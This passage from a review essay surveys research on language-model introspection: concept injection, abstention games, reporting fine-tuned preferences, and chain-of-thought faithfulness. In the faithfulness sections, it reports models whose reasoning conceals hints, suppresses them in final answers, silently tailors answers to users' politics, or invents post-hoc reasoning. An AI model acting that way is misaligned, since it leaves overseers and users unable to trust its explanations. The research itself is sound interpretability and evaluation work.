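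The paper also offers evidence that these injections do more than push the model towards "yes". The researchers took pairs of concepts that the model detected well and injected the difference between their vectors in each direction. If the model detected injections along a single line from "no" to "yes", at most one direction could work, because the other would push it towards "no". But for 23.3% of these pairs, both directions led the model to report an injection.

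Before developers trained it to act as an assistant, Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. A version of OLMo did not detect injections reliably after supervised fine-tuning, but did after direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Much of the improvement may come from learning to answer "no" when nothing has been injected. That would explain why, even before preference optimisation, OLMo could identify which sentence had been altered, since that test did not allow "none" as an answer.

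Some training seems to keep models from reporting what they detect. When researchers removed a pattern of activations associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while its false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Lederman and Mahowald found that in trials where their models denied any injection, "yes" was often 10 to 1,000 times more likely relative to "no" in the middle layers than on control trials, but the last layers suppressed it. A model may therefore register an injection but deny it, so low success rates do not necessarily show that models have little ability to detect changes.

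### Detecting an injection or just something odd

Singh and colleagues accept that an injection gives the model information about its activations that it could not have found in the text, but they think the model may be responding to oddness in general. In Lindsey's experiment, only the trials with an injection were unusual, so a model that detected anything unusual would do just as well as one that detected injections.

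Singh and colleagues therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they injected nothing but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's results, also frequently reported injected thoughts in these trials. When the researchers added an answer option saying that the prompt had been manipulated, Llama performed close to chance, and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

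This shows that the models are bad at telling where a disturbance comes from, but it is less clear that it shows they are not introspecting. The gaslight prompt may have put the model in an unusual state that it noticed without knowing the cause, just as a person can notice that she feels strange without knowing whether she is ill or has had too much coffee. Singh and colleagues recognise that a system could monitor its own states without knowing what caused them. Zou and colleagues go further and argue that detecting an internal change is introspective access, provided the report meets Lindsey's criteria.

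Some evidence also suggests that odd text does not always lead a model to claim that it detects an injection. In Lederman and Mahowald's experiment, each model appeared to have given the odd reply "Bread" to a set of instructions, but neither claimed to detect an injection unless there was one. However, one strange word may affect a model much less than an instruction to be obsessed with something, and the two experiments used different models.

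It is harder to tell whether the models represent their own states at all. Singh and colleagues compare ordinary computer programs, which use values stored in memory, with programs that can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. All language models use their activations, for example to classify a film review as positive, but they can do this without representing those activations. Even a model that could perfectly distinguish injections from strange prompts might do so by recognising the typical effects of an injection, without representing its own states.

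This is much like the dispute about whether an uncertain monkey represents its uncertainty or only the risky test in front of it. Singh and colleagues draw the same comparison and note that progress with animals required neural as well as behavioural evidence. Researchers have a large advantage with language models because they can observe everything that happens inside them. Finding the gates and routers is a good start, but a chain of components leading from a disturbance to the word "yes" is compatible with either interpretation.

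### Facts an outsider could not infer

Concept injection puts a model in a situation it would never normally encounter, but other experiments test whether models have privileged access to facts about how they normally work. According to Lederman and Mahowald, Binder and colleagues found that a model could predict its own behaviour more accurately than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. If both had relied on the same examples and general knowledge, the second model should have done about as well.

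This is good evidence of privileged access, although the ability appeared only after fine-tuning. Singh and colleagues point out that the first model might be simulating itself, by working out what it would say and then reporting some feature of the answer. You could likewise predict how you would finish a sentence without examining what makes you finish it that way. Self-simulation counts as introspection if the definition requires only privileged access, but not if the model must also represent the process that produces its behaviour.

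The results on language are less encouraging. In an earlier paper, Song and colleagues tested whether models could introspect about their own knowledge of language, and Lederman and Mahowald report that the relatively small models failed. It is a little surprising that a model might be able to predict its own behaviour but not report what it knows about language, but the first result came from models trained for the task.

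Some apparently positive results depend on facts that were not private to the models. Ji-An and colleagues gave models sentences with labels based on the models' own activations, and found that the models could learn to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues showed that simple classifiers could predict such labels equally well from the words alone. When Singh and colleagues used labels that were not systematically related to the sentences' meaning, the models did little better than if they had always chosen the more common label.

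Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could control their activations. When they asked models to write sentences that imitated one of the labels, the activations changed accordingly. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) object in *In-Context Neurofeedback* that a model could do this just by writing an obviously kind sentence when the examples were kind. They borrowed a stricter method from experiments in which people learn to change their brain activity by watching a score.

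In their version, the model had to write the same sentence on every turn. A probe measured some feature of its activations, such as positive sentiment towards the sentence, and the model received a score out of 100. The researchers told it to maximise the score but did not explain how they calculated it. In some sessions positive activations earned points, in others negative ones did, and in others the score was random. After 50 turns, a model that could control its activations should have moved them in whichever direction earned points.

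None of the four models did so reliably. With the sentiment sentences, for example, activations in the middle layer became more positive over time under all three kinds of scoring. Some effects were statistically significant, but they were small and varied between models and sets of sentences. These results count against the earlier claim, though the new task was very demanding. A model had to both discover which feature affected the score and control it, and failing at either would give the same result.

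Lindsey had more success when the prompt gave the model a target. While writing a sentence unrelated to aquariums, Opus 4.1 represented aquariums more strongly if it was asked to think about them than if it was asked not to. The other Claude models showed a similar effect. However, a model might give more weight to the word "aquariums" in its instructions, which wouldn't require monitoring its activations.

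### Declining to answer

Ackerman and others have adapted the opt-out tests that psychologists use with monkeys. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model can answer a difficult question or pass it to a teammate whose record it has seen. The aim is for the team to answer as many questions correctly as possible, so a model that can tell which questions it will probably get wrong should pass those to the teammate.

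Ackerman tested 17 models, counting versions with and without extended reasoning separately, on four sets of questions. Many tended to pass on questions they had got wrong in an earlier test. But after allowing for visible signs of difficulty, such as a question's topic and length, the correlation between passing and earlier errors was never above 0.3, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Several models passed on more of the questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet helped its team do better than the stronger player would have done alone, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two sets of questions.

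In the Second Chance Game, Ackerman told a model that its earlier answer to a question was wrong and asked for a different one, without showing it the earlier answer. To do well, the model had to work out what it would have said. Many models changed their answers more often than when told only that the earlier answer had been lost, but at most about half as often as they should have. For three OpenAI models, none of the simpler strategies Ackerman considered, such as picking an implausible answer, could explain the results. These results weakly support Binder and colleagues' finding, but they are useful because Ackerman's models had no special training for the task.

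In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions and measured its confidence in each answer from the token probabilities. GPT-4o got 63.7% right. When they asked the questions again and let it abstain, it abstained on 56.6% and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its earlier confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would abstain than the difficulty of the question.

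This resembles the gap between chosen and forced tests in monkeys, but GPT-4o would presumably have done far better than 69.1% if it had consistently answered only the questions it was most confident about. Its confidence was higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one about 90% of the time.

Kumaran and colleagues then changed the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They made a vector from the difference in activations between trials where the model was much more confident in its best answer than in abstaining and trials where the two were closer. Adding the vector reduced abstention to 7.0%, while subtracting it increased abstention to 66.5%. They conclude that confidence causally affects whether the model answers or abstains. However, they defined the vector partly by the model's confidence in abstaining, so it may represent the choice to answer as well as confidence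 that the answer is right.

Response competition could also explain when GPT-4o abstained, because abstaining was one of five options that competed directly with each other. One piece of evidence against this is that when the researchers asked the model in a separate step how confident it was, its answer helped predict whether it would abstain, even after they controlled for the token probabilities. And in a version of Ackerman's game, models could still succeed when they had to decide whether to answer or delegate without giving an answer.

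*Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models have some success at metacognition but that substantial gaps remain. Most of these results come from models that are now well behind the best ones, and Lindsey's and Ackerman's experiments both suggest that newer models tend to do better. The newest models in Ackerman's study, Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, came out in August 2025. But progress was uneven, since GPT-5 tended not to delegate and Opus 4.1's explanations of its decisions often contradicted one another.

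### Noticing a planted state and acting on it

Detecting an injected thought about bread is not in itself a sign of rationality, because the model is not responding to a reason to believe anything about bread. Failing to notice an injection is hardly a sign of irrationality either, because models do not encounter injections in ordinary use.

Detection could still help a model be rational. If the woman with the hallucinogenic pill in her coffee noticed that her mind was working strangely, she would have some reason to doubt that she had seen apples in the cupboard, even if she had no idea what was wrong. Similarly, a model that detected only that something unusual was happening would have an undermining defeater for conclusions it reached at the time.

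To benefit from this, the model would have to treat those conclusions with more caution, but concept injection experiments usually measure only what it reports. Zou and colleagues mention research by Rivera and Africa which found that detecting an intervention and resisting its influence are separate. A model may therefore notice that something is pushing it towards an answer and give that answer anyway. A more direct test would be to inject a vector that favours a false answer and see whether the models that notice the injection also become less confident or check their work.

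The opt-out experiments have more to do with responding to reasons. A model has good reason to abstain from a question it would probably get wrong, and models seem to be somewhat sensitive to this, as monkeys are. This sensitivity could be unreflective, since a model can respond to its low confidence without thinking of it as a reason. But when Kumaran and colleagues artificially raised Gemma's confidence, it answered 93% of the questions, compared with 33.5% when they lowered it. The answers it gave with raised confidence were also right slightly less often (53.7% compared with 59.2%). Gemma's confidence affected whether it answered, but it apparently did not detect that this confidence had become a poor guide to whether it was right.

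## Whether language models can report why they chose

A model can notice an injected concept, or decline a question it would get wrong, without knowing why it prefers one option to another. People often ask each other to explain their preferences and usually get a fluent answer. How much we should expect of a language model depends partly on how accurate those human answers are.

### How well people explain their choices

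*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

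In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name a detergent, among other things. Memorising the pairs raised the rate of answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but when asked why they had said "Tide", they talked about liking the box or about their mothers using it. People also cited causes that had no effect. Some people read a passage from a novel that included a description of a messy crib, and 86% of them said the description made the passage more moving. Readers whose copy left it out were just as moved.

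Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices using general theories about what usually causes what, rather than by observing their own thinking. Their explanations are right when the theory happens to fit. As evidence, Nisbett and Wilson noted that readers who had not seen the description of the crib predicted almost exactly the effect that the other readers wrongly reported.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, and the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (Adair and Spinner, 1981) argues that the review of earlier research was selective and that participants' beliefs about what the experimenters wanted could account for the results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that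 people have misread the stocking experiment, because it tested whether shoppers knew what had caused their decision process, not whether they knew the process itself. If being last made the rightmost pair seem finer, a shopper who said she chose it because it seemed finer would have been right about her decision without knowing that the pair's position had influenced how it seemed to her.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested more directly whether people know how they choose. Participants made 100 choices between homes or between films, which differed in nine attributes, and then said how much weight they had given to each attribute. The correlation between each participant's reported weights and the weights estimated from their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. For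 the homes, 147 decision scientists had predicted an average of 0.44.

Other people then tried to work out the weights from a participant's choices, with a bonus for accuracy. Their correlations were lower than the participants' own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence that the participants were not just applying general theories or drawing conclusions from their own choices. But about half of those choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without such participants, the averages fell slightly, to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Unlike the shoppers, the participants also knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing.

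These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. People may know quite well how much they care about a home's size and still miss an influence they would never have counted as a reason.

The shoppers overlooked an effect of position, but nobody thinks this shows they were incapable of having reasons. So it would be unfair to require a model to list everything that influenced its choice, but it is reasonable to expect it to be about as accurate as people are in describing the considerations it weighed, and more accurate than an outsider who has seen the same choices. A bank that uses a model to approve loans might want much more than this, because it needs to know whether it can rely on the model. People's self-knowledge might not be good enough for that purpose either.

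### Teaching a model hidden preferences

A model's account of its preferences is hard to check without knowing what they are. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) addressed this by creating the preferences. They fine-tuned two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on 5,000 choices made by 100 characters, such as Macbeth choosing between condos. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of the options' five attributes. The training examples included the choices but not the weights.

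Suppose Gregor Samsa is choosing between two washing machines based on just three attributes, with weights of 100 for noise, −60 for price and 20 for capacity. To score a machine, we rescale each attribute to run from 0 to 1 across its range, multiply it by its weight and add up the results. The score is U(x) = Σ pᵢ(xᵢ − minᵢ)/(maxᵢ − minᵢ), where pᵢ is the weight for attribute i.

| Attribute (range) | Weight | Machine A | Machine B |
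|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (40–80 decibels) | 100 | 50 dB: 0.25 × 100 = 25 | 70 dB: 0.75 × 100 = 75 |
| Price ($300–$900) | −60 | $450: 0.25 × −60 = −15 | $600: 0.5 × −60 = −30 |
| Capacity (5–11 kg) | 20 | 11 kg: 1 × 20 = 20 | 5 kg: 0 × 20 = 0 |
| Score | | 30 | 45 |

Gregor chooses machine B, although it is louder, smaller and more expensive. A model that learns from many such choices should start to choose as he would. The researchers then give it new pairs of machines and calculate which weights best explain its choices. In a separate conversation, they ask it to state the weights. Suppose it has learned Gregor's weights exactly. If it answers 90, −40 and 10, the correlation between the reported and actual weights is 0.99. If it instead guesses what an ordinary shopper would want and answers −70, −90 and 50, the correlation is 0.13.

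In the real experiment, the correlation was 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Without the fine-tuning, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01 on the same questions, so common sense explains very little of the accuracy. The models also couldn't look back at their choices, which they had made in other conversations.

Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models to report the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also raised the correlation for 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to imagine for themselves, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

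These figures are roughly as good as the human ones. Morris and colleagues calculated a correlation for each person to get their averages of 0.57 to 0.86. When they analysed everyone's weights together, which is closer to what Plunkett and colleagues did with the models, the relationship was weaker, between 0.52 and 0.74. So on this narrow task, the models met the first part of the demand, because their descriptions of what they weighed were about as accurate as people's.

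It is less clear that the fine-tuned models did better than an informed outsider would. The models without fine-tuning had never seen the characters' choices, so they were not like the observers in the human study. A better comparison would be a second model that studied all the same choices and then estimated the weights. The fine-tuned model had seen 50 of Macbeth's choices in training, and it may simply have learned what Macbeth likes from them, as a reader might.

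### Accurate reports and grounded ones

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. They point out that fine-tuning might have taught a model to choose a certain way and, as a side effect, to describe itself correctly, without any "looking inward". The network might, for example, store Gregor's weights twice, once where it makes choices and once where it answers questions about him. Its reports would then be faithful, because they match its choices, but not grounded, because the process they describe would not cause them. If further training changed only the first copy, the model would keep describing preferences that it no longer acted on.

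Atkinson and colleagues looked inside models for evidence of grounding. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 32B and saved copies of the model (checkpoints) during training. The model learned to use weights close to the intended ones long before it could report its weights accurately. At an early checkpoint, the correlation between the intended weights and those the model used was already 0.82, but the correlation between the weights it used and those it reported was about 0.25. At a later checkpoint, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers never trained the model to report its weights.

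Smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose about as well but never became good at reporting. When Atkinson and colleagues let the large model write out some reasoning before answering, its reports were fairly accurate even at early checkpoints, an exception to the pattern otherwise seen in that model. This was a single run, and they don't explain the result. Perhaps writing first lets the model try out a few imaginary choices and see what it prefers. Its report would then be accurate for the same sort of reason that an observer's can be.

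How accurately a model reports its preferences seems to depend on where they are located in the network. When the researchers removed the effects of training one layer at a time, they found that the late checkpoint's preferences depended on layers five or six places earlier than the early checkpoint's. They then tried to control the location in Qwen3 14B, a 40-layer model that could not report accurately after ordinary training. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers and froze the rest, it reported much more accurately. Training only later layers did not help, so the improvement did not come just from changing fewer weights. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the network already has machinery for putting information into words, and that this machinery can use a preference only if an earlier layer supplies it.

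The researchers' most direct evidence concerns whether choices and reports depend on the same parts of the network. They used adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that can be trained without changing the original network. They trained 32 pairs of adapters, each pair on a single new character, with one adapter added to the early checkpoint and the other to the late checkpoint. Both chose well, but only the one on the late checkpoint gave accurate reports. The researchers estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports, then measured how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 would mean the patterns were the same, and a score near 0 would mean they were unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the inaccurate ones.

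They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. This would be surprising if the network had stored the preferences twice, so it suggests that the same stored preferences produced both the choices and the reports, at least to some extent.

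We can't yet use the method to judge whether to believe a particular model. The scores of the two groups overlapped, and within a single model, similarity was only weakly related to how accurately it reported each character's preferences (r = 0.20). Atkinson and colleagues mention a possible "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate even though they come from a separate mechanism. Even if a report and a choice share a cause, the choice may not have caused the report. The model has not written down any choice when it states its weights, so its report may come from a standing preference rather than from a process of choosing. A person's statement that she hates noisy machines can likewise come from her actual dislike of them, even if she doesn't remember how she chose the one she owns. Her dislike is still a much better basis for explaining her choice than a general theory about shoppers.

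### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning appears to explain how the model reaches its answer. To test whether it does, researchers usually add something to the question that favours one answer, find the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether the reasoning mentions what they added.

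An early version of this test resembles the stocking experiment. As *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered multiple-choice options to bias models towards a particular one. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option they were biased towards, never mentioned the order, and wrote detailed arguments for wrong answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

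Later measurements of other models are often higher, but they vary widely. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models with public weights 498 questions, with and without hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. According to Young's main judge, a language model, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed 1.6 Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale, and larger models did not consistently have higher rates.

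The rates also depended on the kind of hint and on the judging method. Young's second method searched the reasoning for telltale phrases, such as "the professor said", and counted any match as an acknowledgement. A panel of three models judged the rest.

| What the hint told the model | Main judge | Phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
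| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The largest disagreement is about the hint that gives a professor's opinion. The main judge had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint, not just whether the reasoning mentioned it. A model might write that a professor favours C, say it will work out the problem itself, and then argue for C. This mentions the professor without admitting to being influenced. Differences like this, along with Young's more explicit hints, may help explain why DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here and 39% in the earlier study.

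Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer a user would read. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young takes this to suggest that models suppress what they have recognised. Some of the difference may arise because the models were asked for one answer to a multiple-choice question, not for an account of how they reached it.

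Hints in exam questions are fairly conspicuous. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation closer to ordinary use, in which a model learns a user's opinions and adjusts its answer to suit them. In one scenario, a county board is voting on whether to resettle Afghan refugees. The model either saw a plain summary of the user's politics or had to infer them from emails or browsing history. This material came either in the user's message or from a tool, such as a program that retrieves emails.

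Gema and colleagues asked whether the model's reasoning contained a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter test than whether it mentioned the user's politics. Suppose 50 of 100 answers follow the user's preference, and the reasoning for 20 of those 50 contains a decision to do so. Then the model records its decision in 40% of the answers that follow the preference, and 30% of all its answers follow the preference without a recorded decision.

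All 15 models, again with public weights, recorded the decision less often when the preference came from a tool than when it came from the user. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference, even among preferences they rated as equally clear. When the models were told to name every source and explain how it had shaped the answer, the gap between user and tool narrowed for seven models and widened for four. Where it narrowed, this was often because the model had become less open about preferences in the user's message.

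When a model adapts its answer to a user's politics without saying so, anyone who reads its reasoning to find out why it gave that answer will miss something important. The explanation is not necessarily false, because the model can leave out the influence without denying it.

Planted hints also reveal only the influences researchers thought to plant. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes research by Arcuschin and colleagues that avoids this problem by looking for contradictions. A model may answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y, and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X, giving reasons both times. Something other than the facts about X and Y, perhaps a tendency to say "yes", must have influenced at least one of those answers.

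Sometimes researchers can see the mismatch inside the model. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), Anthropic's researchers traced the computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found cases where it made up a plausible chain of reasoning to support an answer it had been given, which they could not have learned from the text alone.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that written reasoning tends to be more faithful when a model needs it to get the answer. When the model doesn't need it, the reasoning can be "performative", continuing long after the model has settled on an answer. A person doing long division on paper does much of the calculation on the page, so her working is a good guide to how she got the answer, without her having to observe her own mind and describe it. Such reasoning can be accurate and causally important without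 being introspection. It can also be incomplete, since her working won't show why she decided to divide.

### Explaining a choice and justifying it

Suppose that a model trained on Gregor's choices reports giving noise a weight of 100, and that this report is both faithful and grounded. The report helps explain why the model chose machine B, but it doesn't justify the choice, because it gives no reason to want a loud washing machine. Gregor would have such a reason if he were hard of hearing and wanted to know when the cycle had finished. But the model's preference came from a random number, not from a reason of that kind.

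A justification can likewise fail as an explanation. Suppose a model adopts an answer because a professor favours it, then writes a sound proof that the answer is correct. The proof is an excellent reason to accept the answer, but it doesn't explain why the model chose it. The professor's opinion does explain the choice, and it also gives some justification, since an expert's opinion is evidence. The order of the options is not evidence, so a model that truthfully wrote "I chose this because it came first" would explain its choice and reveal that it had no justification.

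Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Norm*, think a model's justifications are worth studying even if it produces them after the fact. They draw on theories of accountability, in which others judge an actor by the explanation it offers, not by its hidden processes. They fine-tuned three fairly small models on rules that reversed ordinary norms of fairness, and then gave them moral dilemmas. The models' justifications shifted from safety towards self-interest, such as avoiding bad consequences. Such shifts can help an auditor trace how training has changed what a model offers as a good reason. However, a justification can show this without showing why the model chose, just as a lawyer's closing speech shows what the lawyer expects to count as a good reason but not necessarily what the lawyer believes.

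An agent that accurately cites a good reason for its choice may never have judged that reason to be good. If Gregor's largest weight had been −100 for price, a model that reported this weight truthfully would have cited a good reason to buy a washing machine. But the same training could have given the model a weight of 100, and it would presumably have reported its preference for expensive machines just as accurately. The accuracy of the report is therefore no evidence that the model has assessed low prices and found them to be a good reason, as philosophers who require reflection ask. It would be stronger evidence if the model stopped giving weight to price when it learned that the machine was a gift.

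## Whether AI systems respond to reasons

If a model stopped giving weight to price when it learned that a washing machine was a gift, it would seem to be responding to a reason. But language models learn from text written by people who respond to reasons, so a model might write what such a person would write without responding to reasons itself. Some philosophers think models can only imitate people in this way, however well they behave. Others think current models already respond to reasons. It helps to check what each argument implies about humans and other animals. An argument is probably wrong if it implies that people don't respond to reasons, or that rivers do.

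### Whether optimisation rules out norms

Many developers train models by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a single score, and training adjusts the language model to give answers that score highly. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that norms cannot govern a system built this way. A norm such as "don't assert what you have no evidence for" is supposed to be a boundary that other considerations can't outweigh, but with a single score, enough of one thing can make up for the loss of any other. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

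Sarma also thinks an agent must be able to stop when it is about to cross a boundary. A pilot whose instruments contradict one another stops relying on them, whereas an autopilot keeps calculating the best course from bad readings. The alarm that stops the pilot has to come from outside the pilot's reasoning, like the pain that makes us pull a hand off a stove. A malfunctioning mind can't be trusted to work out that it is malfunctioning, and any further reasoning used as a check would need checking too. Sarma thinks optimising systems have nothing outside the optimisation that could interrupt it, so when a model refuses a request, refusing is just the highest-scoring output, and a cleverly worded prompt can make compliance score higher.

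An obvious objection is that evolution optimised humans too. Sarma replies that natural selection favoured fitness, but the creatures it produced carry out particular adaptations and do not calculate their fitness from moment to moment. This is a good reply, but it seems to apply equally well to language models. Training favours a high score, but the finished model doesn't normally calculate any reward when it answers a question. It just runs the mechanisms training has left in it. If selection could produce a mechanism that interrupts other processes, it is hard to see why training could not. Sarma points out that everything inside a model must eventually be converted into scores for tokens. But this doesn't show that models lack norms, because everything in a pilot's brain must eventually be converted into signals to muscles, and pilots still have norms.

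The demand for boundaries also seems too strong. A gazelle that puts up with some danger when it is very thirsty may have no boundary it would never cross, so it might count as a mere instrument on Sarma's view, which allows nothing between agents and instruments. Most people would break a promise to save a life, even though the promise still gives them a reason to keep it. Responding to evidence also involves trade-offs, since a glimpse of food can outweigh a rattle. Even if Sarma is right about boundaries, models could still respond to the many reasons that have to be weighed against others.

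### Reasons as a social practice

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, starts from Brandom's idea that people learn to understand claims by giving and asking for reasons. Someone who makes a claim commits herself to defending it if challenged, and she bears the consequences if she can't. On Fenoglio's view, a chatbot's output carries no such commitment until people take it up. In a 2023 case that Sarma discusses, lawyers had to answer for filing a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented.

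Fenoglio describes the criterion as "not behavioral but positional". To meet it, a model must have a position in a practice where participants hold one another accountable, and on this view no behaviour could show that it has one. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

This is a plausible view of accountability, but a much less plausible view of responding to reasons. It would exclude gazelles and babies, and it has trouble with some adults. If a court refuses to hear a woman's testimony because of her caste, she loses her standing as a witness, but her beliefs still respond to what she saw. Conversely, a parliament could give a chatbot legal standing without changing how the chatbot handles evidence. Fenoglio could reply that the woman still has standing among her friends and family, and that she learned to reason with them. That may be so,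 but it concerns how she acquired the ability, which she could keep even if everyone stopped listening to her.

Rousse (2026), in *Toward Criteria for Artificial Self-Consciousness*, also connects reasons with accountability, but describes capacities that a system could have or lack, including keeping a commitment over time, noticing when it conflicts with new evidence, and explaining oneself to others. Rousse asks whether language models revise a claim because it has turned out to be mistaken or merely change state when they get new input. Rousse contrasts people with a cat that has learned to expect food when it hears a tin opener but can't ask whether the sound is good evidence of food.

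That may be true of cats, but it is less clearly true of the chimpanzees that stopped relying on a rattling sound when they saw a stone that could have made it. They could not have explained themselves, so some capacities on Rousse's list can apparently exist without the others. Rousse's question about models is still a good one, and experiments can answer part of it. A model that merely reacts to new input should often change its answer when it has no reason to.

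### Conditions that models may already meet

In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) argues that current models arguably show weak reasons-responsiveness, a term from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's work on moral responsibility. An agent has it if, in at least one alternative situation, it would recognise a sufficient reason to act differently and act on it. Developers want models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but these aims often conflict, as when a friend asks what you think of his mediocre novel. Sekatskaya argues that no fixed rule could handle such cases, so a model must be able to track what its users want and why. Sekatskaya suggests that a model that can respond to its users' reasons could also respond to its own.

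One answer is that tracking someone's reasons is different from being moved by them. A novelist can work out what a jealous husband would take as a reason to search his wife's desk without having any reason to search it herself. The condition is also very easy to meet. A man who would stop shouting only if a passer-by wore a green hat, which he takes to be an excellent reason for silence, would meet it. Fischer and Ravizza require more than this for moral responsibility, including an understandable pattern in the reasons that the agent recognises. The condition must also require that the agent recognise reasons, because otherwise it would include thermostats, which also behave differently in other situations. But then we can't apply it to models without already knowing whether they recognise reasons, which is the point in dispute.

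*Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) avoids that problem with a purely behavioural condition called meta-reflection. This is the capacity to keep doing as well as one's limitations allow when those limitations change. For example, someone who is multiplying large numbers and loses her scrap paper might switch to a method that needs less memory. Fleig-Goldstein argues that having this capacity with respect to a goal is necessary and sufficient for having a normative commitment to it. The commitment is stronger if fewer obstacles defeat it. A vegan who would eat meat only when starving on a desert island is more strongly committed than one who eats it whenever a restaurant serves nothing else.

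On this account, language models have real but limited commitments. If a user told GPT-3 that 3 + 3 is 7, it would often apologise and agree, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign of a commitment to rational norms. Some image generators did worse when asked for a room with no elephant. They drew a room with an elephant, apologised, and drew another elephant. Dogs that resist considerable temptation to take food from the table also have commitments, though probably not strong enough for us to hold them responsible.

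Fleig-Goldstein considers the objection that a stream also takes a new route downhill when a rock blocks its path, and accepts that streams might have very weak commitments. This reply is consistent, but it makes the account less useful for deciding what responds to reasons. A stream has no point of view from which anything could count in favour of reaching the valley. If it can still meet the condition, a model that meets it may not be responding to reasons either. GPT-4's firmness is also ambiguous, because it may have learned never to accept corrections to simple sums. We could test this by checking how it responds when the user is right.

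### Acting for reasons by degrees

In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung treats agency as having five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality, which is the capacity to act for reasons. A system can score highly on some and poorly on others. Someone who can move only her eyes has little efficacy, because she can hardly affect the world without help, but she may plan and act for reasons as well as anyone.

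Dung discusses Patrick Butlin's proposal that some reinforcement learning systems already act for reasons. These systems represent what their actions would lead to and how valuable the results would be, so they act on facts that favour those actions, given their goals. Dung thinks this shows only goal-directedness. If goal-directedness were enough, the brain's calculations for guiding an arm might count as acting for reasons, although the person has no access to them. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons, then endorse or revise them. Its beliefs need not be exactly like ours, but they must combine flexibly with different goals and change with new evidence. Dung leaves open whether an agent could act for reasons in some less demanding way.

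An account with dimensions is less likely to prove too much, because it can describe what a gazelle has without treating it as either a person or a thermostat. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, similarly use seven capacities, and call a sponge larva and a robotic vacuum cleaner agents of a very limited kind. However, an account of this kind still has to specify what comes in degrees. For responding to reasons, one sensible measure is how many kinds of change in the evidence a system can respond to correctly, including changes that give it a reason to stay put.

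### Taking away a reason

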